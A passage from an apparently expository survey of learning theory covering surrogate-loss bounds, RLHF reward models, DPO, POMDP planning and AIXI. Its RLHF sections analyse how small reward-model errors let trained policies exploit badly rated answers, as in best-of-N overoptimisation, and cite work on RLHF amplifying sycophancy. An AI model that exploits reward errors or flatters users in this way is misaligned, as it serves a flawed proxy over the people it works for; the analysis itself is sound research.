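| Surrogate loss | ψ(θ) | Excess surrogate loss that guarantees an excess 0–1 error of at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.00005 |
| Squared hinge | θ² | 0.0001 |
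| Hinge | θ | 0.01 |

The first two bounds are so demanding because a wrong prediction adds very little surrogate loss when an input's two labels are almost equally likely. If p is never between 0.3 and 0.7, the excess 0–1 error is at most about 4.8 times the excess exponential loss.

### Restricted classes of classifiers

The theorem compares the classifier with the best of all possible functions, but a learner searches only a limited class, such as linear functions. Within such a class, minimising a calibrated loss can produce a very poor classifier.

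Suppose the score must have the form wx for a single number w. In 90% of cases x is 1 and the label is +1, and in the other 10% x is 10 and the label is −1. Any positive w has an error of 10%, and any negative w has an error of 90%. The average surrogate loss is 0.9φ(w) + 0.1φ(−10w), whose slope at w = 0 is (0.9 − 1)φ′(0). The slope is positive for every calibrated convex loss, so the minimum lies at a negative w, and more data wouldn't change this.

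Pranjal Awasthi, Anqi Mao, Mehryar Mohri and Yutao Zhong developed bounds that take the class into account. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, collects them. In these "H-consistency bounds", H is the class, and excess means excess over the best member of H:

excess 0–1 error + M₀₁ ≤ Γ(excess surrogate loss + M_φ).

Γ is an increasing function, with Γ(t) = t for the hinge loss if the class can produce every possible score at each input. The minimizability gaps M₀₁ and M_φ are each the lowest average loss in the class minus the average loss we would get by choosing the best member separately for each input.

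In the example, the hinge loss is lowest at w = −0.1, where it averages 0.99. Choosing w separately for each input would bring it to 0, so the gap M_φ is 0.99. The gap M₀₁ is 0.1. Even for a perfectly trained classifier, the bound guarantees only that the excess error is at most 0.89, and the actual excess is 0.8. If both gaps were zero, the bound would guarantee that a perfectly trained classifier has no excess error. But Zhong points out that the gaps depend on the data distribution and that a learner can't expect to estimate or reduce them.

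The form of Γ still matters when the gaps are small. Zhong proves that smooth losses generally give a square-root rate, as in the first two rows of the table. The hinge loss gives a linear rate, but its kink slows optimisation. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) combines a linear rate with smoothness by using a loss that is a straight line for margins between −1 and 1 and curves smoothly outside that range. Because this loss has no curvature near zero, even a slight imbalance between the labels moves the best score to the end of the straight part. On a version of the CIFAR-10 image benchmark with corrupted labels, it beat cross-entropy loss by 2.6%.

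### Rewards from pairwise choices

Reward models usually come from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns to produce answers with high predicted reward. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, the usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a hidden reward r and

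P(people choose a over b) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

A difference of 2.2 in reward means people choose the better answer 90% of the time. The training loss for each comparison is again the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the predicted reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one.

Only differences in reward affect the choices, so adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. This is harmless because it doesn't change which answer is best. A more serious problem arises when no chain of comparisons links two groups of answers, because the difference in reward between the groups is then arbitrary. Comparisons that one answer nearly always wins also reveal little about the size of the difference. A comparison between answers whose rewards differ by 5 carries about 1/38 as much Fisher information as one between equally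 good answers.

The model assumes that everyone has the same rewards. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer answer a to answer b, while a seriously harms the other 40%. If people always choose what is better for them, the fitted reward of a is higher than that of b by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4, because it depends on how many people prefer a and not on how much the choice matters to them.

More comparisons may not even reveal that people disagree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports Qin and colleagues' result that pairwise choices can't identify the mix of preferences in a population. If half the population ranks three answers a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them b, a, c and half c, a, b. A designer who wants to spare everyone their least favourite answer should choose b in the first population and a in the second, but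 anonymous single comparisons look the same in both. Having people rank all three answers would distinguish the two populations.

Majorities can also form a cycle, in which a usually beats b, b usually beats c, and c usually beats a. No reward reproduces this, so the fitted reward depends on which pairs the designer collected most often. Answer a gets the highest reward if most comparisons are of a with b and of b with c, but b does if most are of b with c and of c with a. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a subtler case with two groups of answers. People's choices favour the first group on average (measured in log-odds), yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward gives that group the lower average reward.

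### From reward error to a bad policy

Now suppose a true reward r exists and the fitted reward r̂ is close to it. Let η be the average of |r̂ − r| over the data. Let C be the state–action concentrability from the bounds for recorded data, also called the coverage coefficient, which is the largest factor by which a policy overuses some state and action (or answer) compared with the data. For a policy π with true value V(π) and predicted value V̂(π),

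|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ Cη,

because the average error under π is at most C times the average error under the data. As with an estimated environment, the agent may overrate its own policy and underrate the best one, so the policy with the highest predicted value loses at most 2Cη. C must be large enough for both policies. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a version of the inequality for squared errors, with the root mean square of the same ratio in place of its maximum.

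The guarantee can be uninformative when the coverage coefficient C is large. Suppose an agent has a good action with a true reward of 0.9, which the reward model predicts exactly, and a bad action with a true reward of 0, for which the model predicts 1. If the bad action makes up 1% of the data, the average error η is only 0.01, but the agent always takes the bad action and loses 0.9. Here C is 100, so the bound 2Cη is 2, which is correct but no help because the loss can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A test on new comparisons would hardly detect the mistake, since only about 2% of random pairs contain both actions. If the bad action made up one millionth of the data, the average error would be 10⁻⁶ and the agent would still lose 0.9.

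Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study this "error-regret mismatch" in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, where regret means the final policy's shortfall. They show that if every state–action pair has positive probability in the data, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. This agrees with the bound above, since C is then at most 1 divided by the smallest of these probabilities. But for any fixed error ε above zero, some data distributions allow high regret. This happens if a bad policy uses only state–action pairs that together make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can then give all of these pairs the maximum reward, making the bad policy optimal, while its average error stays below ε.

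Sometimes no choice of data prevents this. If more than 1/ε bad policies have no state–action pairs in common, at least one must account for less than a fraction ε of the data. For ε = 0.01, 101 such policies are enough, and a language model can word a harmful answer in far more ways than that.

In a small environment, the designer can bound C by asking about every state–action pair equally often. With 10 states and 4 actions, C is then at most 40, so an average error of 0.00125 guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.1. Like a PAC bound, this guarantee depends only on known quantities. When the data come from an existing policy, C depends on that policy and can be as hard to know as the smallest transition probability.

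The average error also doesn't reflect whether each mistake is too high or too low, or where it occurs. Underrating an action that is already bad does no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on policy-gradient training, which adjusts a policy in small steps towards higher reward. Training can clearly go wrong when a bad answer has a higher predicted reward than the best one. It can also go wrong when the bad answer's predicted reward is only mediocre, if the model initially gives that answer more often than the best one, because training may then linger on it.

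### Staying close to the data

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, typically the language model before this stage of training. The agent maximises

V̂(π) − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that π gives. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r̂/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

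In the two-action example, if the reference policy takes the bad action 1% of the time, as in the data, the agent's odds of taking it are e^(0.1/β)/99. With β = 0.1 the agent takes it 2.7% of the time, and with β = 0.01 it takes it 99.6% of the time. A strong enough penalty therefore keeps the bad action rare, but it would also have kept the action rare if the reward model had been right about it.

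Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL grows too slowly to protect against reward errors. A policy that always gives an answer with a reference probability of one in a million has a KL of only 13.8, but its coverage coefficient is a million. They propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which amounts to β times the average of π/π_ref over the policy's answers, and this average is a coverage coefficient. With this penalty and β = 0.01, the agent in the example takes the bad action 6% of the time. Values of β aren't directly comparable between the two penalties, but the paper also gives an example where the chi-squared method works with a suitable β and no β makes the KL method comparably good.

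The principle behind this is pessimism. Let b(π) be an upper limit on the error |V̂(π) − V(π)|, such as the policy's own coverage coefficient times η. If π̂ maximises V̂(π) − b(π), then for any other policy π,

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − b(π̂) ≥ V̂(π) − b(π) ≥ V(π) − 2b(π).

The guarantee no longer depends on how well the data cover the learned policy, so only the policy it is compared with needs good coverage. In the example, the bad action scores 1 − 1 = 0 and the good one about 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89, so the agent chooses correctly. But this is weaker than a PAC guarantee, which compares the agent with the best policy overall, because a pessimistic agent may miss an excellent policy that the data barely cover.

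Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that no method can avoid this entirely if it draws answers from a fixed language model and uses a reward model to choose among them. They measure coverage by the average ratio and reward error by its root mean square, e. For any such method, and any coverage level C from 16 up to the largest the model allows, there are a true reward and a reward model for which the method falls at least ¼e√C short of a policy with coverage C.

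The simplest such method, best-of-N, draws N answers and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. In the two-action example, it returns the bad action whenever that action appears among the N draws, which happens 10% of the time for N = 10 and 63% for N = 100. On grade-school maths problems, Huang, Block and colleagues found that accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while a pessimistic variant kept its gains. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) adds that the win rate under the learned reward can hide the decline, because best-of-N beats a single draw with probability N/(N + 1) even as its true shortfall grows.

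### Faster rates for a regularised objective

Recent theory gives better sample bounds when the objective is the penalised value. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) cites a bound of order 1/ε samples for learning an ε-optimal policy from recorded data with good coverage, compared with 1/ε² without the penalty. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) establishes the rate up to logarithmic factors for agents with a generative model, when ε is small enough. The penalty makes the objective strongly concave, so a small error in the policy lowers the objective only by an amount proportional to the square of the error. In the one-step case, the shortfall equals the variance of the reward error under a policy between the learned and optimal ones, divided by 2β.

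Under these bounds, a designer who cares about the unpenalised reward still needs about 1/ε² samples. The penalised optimum can fall short of the best policy π* by up to β · KL(π*, π_ref). If π* always gives an answer that π_ref gives 1% of the time, the KL is 4.6, and β must be about 0.01 to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.05. In general, β has to shrink in proportion to ε. The squared reward error must then shrink like ε², which takes about 1/ε² samples.

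### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It solves the formula for the best KL-penalised policy for the reward:

r(a) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

The constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, so we can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and fit π directly. The policy now implies a reward, and errors in that reward matter as much as before. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the data compare only a with b. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of π(a) to π(b). A policy that gives the third answer 98% of the time and divides the rest between a and b in the right proportion minimizes the loss, however bad the third answer is.

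Huang, Zhan and colleagues change one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), which builds in the chi-squared penalty. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, rewards lie between 0 and R, and the policy class Π contains the best penalised policy, then with a suitable β the shortfall from any chosen policy with coverage C is at most of order

B · e^(2R) · √(C · ln(|Π|/δ)/n),

where n is the number of comparisons and B limits the differences between implied rewards. The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model, because lopsided comparisons carry so little information. The best β depends on C, which the designer usually doesn't know, and a β chosen without it gives a bound with C in place of √C.

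Ordinary DPO has no such guarantee, because the amount of data it needs can depend on the policy in the class that the data cover worst. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO is most attractive when the policy class can represent people's preferences well, and that a separate reward model can be better when data are scarce or the assumptions are doubtful. If people's preferences don't follow any reward, as when majorities form a cycle, the natural target is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of that policy alone is not enough to learn it.

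## Do the conditions still hold with hidden states or unrestricted environments?

The continuity and computability theorems assume that the agent observes the state, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can reset the environment at any time. If the states are hidden, continuity and computability are still sufficient for learnability, though learning and planning can become far harder. Without resets, even the simplest objectives can be unlearnable.

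### Hidden states and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has finitely many states and actions, like an MDP, but the agent doesn't see the state and instead receives an observation after each action. The model specifies T(o, s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s produces observation o and leads to state s′. A policy can depend only on past actions and observations.

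The agent can summarise what it knows in a belief b, which gives each state a probability. After taking action a and observing o, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) · T(o, s′ | s, a) / P(o | b, a),

where P(o | b, a) is the total probability of observing o.

Suppose one of two doors hides a prize and the other a pit, with both arrangements equally likely. A robot can listen before it opens a door, and each time it hears a sound from the prize's side with probability 0.8. One sound from the left raises its belief that the prize is on the left to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. By listening longer, the robot can bring its chance of success as close to 1 as it likes, but never to exactly 1. The objective "eventually reach the prize" therefore has no optimal policy here, although it always has one in a finite MDP.

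### Planning with a known model

If the states are visible and the agent knows the transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy for "eventually reach the goal" in polynomial time. When states are hidden, no program can always decide whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold, even if it has the complete model. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* that no program can even approximate the best chance of reaching a goal to within 1/3 in every POMDP.

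The proof uses a planner to solve the halting problem. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) describes the construction for average reward. For any program, we can build a POMDP with uninformative observations in which every policy scores at most δ, except that one policy scores at least 1 − δ if the program halts. Since δ can be tiny, even a rough estimate of the best score would reveal whether the program halts.

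A finite environment can do this by checking a record that the agent writes. The following sketch simplifies a method that Condon and Lipton published in 1989. Any program can run on a machine with a few counters that change by at most 1 per step. The agent's actions spell out a complete record of a halting run, with a count of n written as n identical symbols, and then repeat it indefinitely. To check the record, the environment has to compare pairs of counts n and m, but it has too few states to store them. It therefore flips hidden coins that land heads with probability 1/2000. On each copy of the record, it secretly runs one of two tests:

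- Test A picks n or m at random for each comparison and flips twice that many coins.
- Test B flips n + m coins for each comparison.

A test succeeds if every coin lands heads. Tests A and B are equally likely to succeed if every pair matches, but A is at least 1,000 times as likely to succeed as B if any pair differs, because (2000^(m−n) + 2000^(n−m))/2 is at least 1,000 whenever n and m differ. The environment sends the agent to the goal if B succeeds before A has succeeded ten times, and to a pit otherwise. A correct record therefore leads to the goal with probability 1 − 2^(−10), or about 0.999, while a false record does so with probability at most 0.01. The tests succeed so rarely that the construction needs an unlimited number of steps.

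"Always stay safe" is easier to plan for than "eventually reach the goal", although neither is learnable in an unknown MDP. Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues (2020), in *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs*, prove that a program can approximate the best chance of staying safe in any known POMDP. The best chance of staying safe for n steps is an upper bound, which falls to the true value as n grows. For a lower bound, the program finds sets of hidden states from which a single plan is certain to stay safe. It then calculates the best chance of being in such a set after n safe steps, where the agent must pick the set from what it has observed. This bound also converges to the true value as n grows. For "eventually reach the goal", the best chance of reaching it within n steps is a lower bound, but no program can compute upper bounds that always converge to the true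 value.

Fijalkow and colleagues found a class of POMDPs in which reaching a goal is also manageable. In these POMDPs, the state, action and observation together determine the next state, so an agent that knows the state never loses track of it. The two-door problem is in this class because the prize doesn't move, but the environment with hidden coins is not. The class also covers an agent that knows its environment is one of finitely many MDPs and has a prior probability for each, because the identity of the environment is then a hidden state that never changes. In the two-button room, for example, an agent with a finite list of possible environments could calculate a plan for reaching the goal that is nearly optimal on average over the prior, though not necessarily in each environment.

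### Why a cutoff still works

For a continuous, computable objective, a program can find a nearly optimal policy in any known POMDP whose probabilities it can compute. It calculates a horizon H, as in the visible case, and lists all deterministic plans for H steps. There are finitely many plans, since each assigns an action to every possible sequence of observations. The program finds each plan's expected score by summing over the hidden trajectories and returns the best plan.

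*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) also shows that the threshold question is undecidable even for discounted reward. This doesn't contradict the point above, because approximations can't settle an exact comparison when the two numbers are equal. The paper extends its negative results to approximation only for undiscounted objectives.

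Hidden states make planning slower. Dynamic programming optimizes discounted reward quickly when states are visible. Lusena and colleagues prove that, when states are hidden, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best, even for a fixed number of steps, unless the complexity classes P and PSPACE are equal. Most theorists doubt that they are.

Learning an unknown POMDP is also possible if the agent can reset and calculate its score from its actions and observations. The proof for visible states treats each history as a separate state, so it never needs the next state to depend only on the current one. Replacing states with observations in that proof gives a PAC guarantee for POMDPs. The sample bound depends on the number of possible observations and not on the number of hidden states, which can be infinite.

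The bound is exponential in H, and some hidden-state problems are that hard. In the earlier example of the keypad with the 20-press code, suppose the hidden state records whether all presses so far were correct. If the robot could see that state, it would find the code after at most 60 failed attempts, because it would make at most three mistakes at each position. If it sees only whether the door opens, it needs about 10^12 attempts, as before, even though it now knows the objective.

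The sets of actions and observations must be finite. Suppose a robot sees one of n pictures, chosen at random, and must press the correct one of two buttons. It has to learn the correct button separately for each picture. If it has learned m of them and the correct buttons for the other pictures are random, its average probability of success is m/n + (1 − m/n)/2. To reach 0.9, it must learn 80% of the pictures, so no fixed number of samples is enough for every n. This is true even though the objective is as continuous as possible, since a single step determines the score.

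### When the probabilities are uncertain too

An agent that estimates transition probabilities from samples knows them only as ranges. In a robust POMDP, an opponent picks the probabilities from given ranges at every step, after seeing the agent's action. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proves that robust POMDPs are equivalent to two-player games with hidden information, and uses known results about such games to classify the POMDP problems. The table gives the results for the case where the opponent sees the state and the agent doesn't. "Exponential time" means that a program can answer the question, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

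| Objective | Can the agent succeed with probability 1? | Can it get arbitrarily close to 1? | Can it guarantee a given probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay safe | Exponential time | Exponential time | Undecidable |
| Eventually reach the goal | Exponential time | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Check the gauge infinitely often | Exponential time | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Keep the pole up from some point on | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

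The first two questions differ in the two-door problem, where the robot can get arbitrarily close to certain success without achieving it. If the opponent's view is also limited, the first question is still open for reaching a goal and for checking infinitely often.

The last column concerns exact thresholds, so it doesn't rule out approximation. None of the four objectives is continuous. With a deadline of 15 steps, the contest would be a finite game, and a program could answer all three questions exactly. Visible states also make every question in the table decidable. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that calculates the exact best probabilities when states are visible, and proves that both the agent and the opponent have optimal memoryless policies.

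### One choice that can't be undone

Suppose a robot's first action takes it permanently through a left or a right door. In world 1, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step and the right door to no reward. In world 2, the doors are swapped. If the robot can reset, it can learn which world it is in from one trial, but otherwise it has to choose before it has any data. A robot that goes left with probability q loses a fraction 1 − q of the best possible score in world 1 and a fraction q in world 2, so it loses at least half in one of them.

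The two-button room relied on a tiny probability p and an objective without a deadline. This example needs neither. It works for discounted reward, a single step's reward, and any other objective that scores two sequences of observations differently, because we can put the better sequence behind the left door in one world and behind the right door in the other. The obstacle is therefore the set of possible environments, and changing the objective removes it only if the choice of door stops mattering.

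Kearns and Singh's algorithm does not need resets because its guarantee for discounted reward applies from the state the agent is in when it finishes learning. A robot that has already taken the wrong door can meet this guarantee, since nothing it does from there can improve its score.

### All computable environments

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an ideal agent for unknown environments. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, including ones with hidden states and permanent mistakes. It gives more prior weight to environments generated by simpler programs, and updates the weights as it observes. It picks the actions with the highest expected discounted reward under this mixture. AIXI is therefore optimal on average over its prior, but not in each environment separately.

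No program can carry out AIXI's calculation. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) measures how far from computable it is, on a scale that corresponds to the number of nested limits a program needs. With one limit, a program eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody can tell when it has. The table gives the number of limits that is always enough for discounted reward.

| Agent | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
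|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never ends | 1 | 0 (computable) |
| AIXI, counting rewards received before an environment ends | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI, counting only histories that continue forever | 3 | 2 |

An agent that knows its environment can stop the calculation at a finite horizon, so its ε-optimal policy is computable. AIXI maximises the same continuous objective, so its extra difficulty comes from the mixture over environments. However long a program waits for a simulated environment's next observation, the observation may still arrive later, so the program can't compute how much weight to give that environment. Exact optimality takes one more limit in every row because the agent must determine whether two actions have exactly equal values.

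The definition of value matters for AIXI because some of the programs in its mixture stop producing observations. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action β gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. Hutter's original infinite-horizon definition counts only histories that continue forever, so β has the higher value. Leike and Hutter use a recursive definition that counts every reward received, so α has the higher value. The recursive value is also easier to approximate because, when rewards are never negative, looking further ahead never lowers it, whereas doing so can lower the original value by revealing that a history ends.

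Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that no version of AIXI is computable. If one were, a computable environment could simulate it, giving no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do and a reward of 1 forever once it does anything else. This environment has some positive prior weight w. AIXI would eventually expect less than w from following its own policy. But deviating would have an expected value of at least w, so AIXI would have to deviate from its own policy.

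Even with unlimited computation, AIXI can act badly because of its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that AIXI doesn't explore enough to correct a bad prior. For example, if the prior gives enough weight to worlds where a certain action leads to permanent punishment, AIXI may never try the action and so never discover that it is harmless. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent that explores more and is computable in the limit. Its average shortfall tends to zero, but the shortfall is measured from the agent's current situation, so an irreversible early mistake, such as choosing the wrong first door, still doesn't count against it.

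### Utility functions other than reward

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* replaces AIXI's discounted reward with any continuous utility function over histories. As in finite MDPs, continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists.

A utility function must also handle environments that stop producing observations. If stopping means that the agent dies, the designer assigns a utility to each finite history. The paper instead proposes treating stopping as ignorance about what happens next and assuming the worst possible continuation.

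Whether stopping means death or ignorance can change which action is better. In an example from the paper, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the environment stops before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t), so always choosing the safe action is worth 1. Always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3 if stopping means death. If stopping means ignorance and every possible reward is 1 or 2, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, so the risky policy is worth 4/3. If a reward of 0 is also possible, the worst continuation gives nothing, and the risky policy is worth 2/3 under both interpretations.

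The paper proves that if the utility is continuous, never negative and approximable from below, then the best value under the ignorance interpretation is also approximable from below, meaning that a program can approach it with estimates that never decrease. Under the death interpretation this can fail when rewards are negative, because dying spares the agent later losses, so the estimate may have to fall when the program's computation shows that an environment continues.
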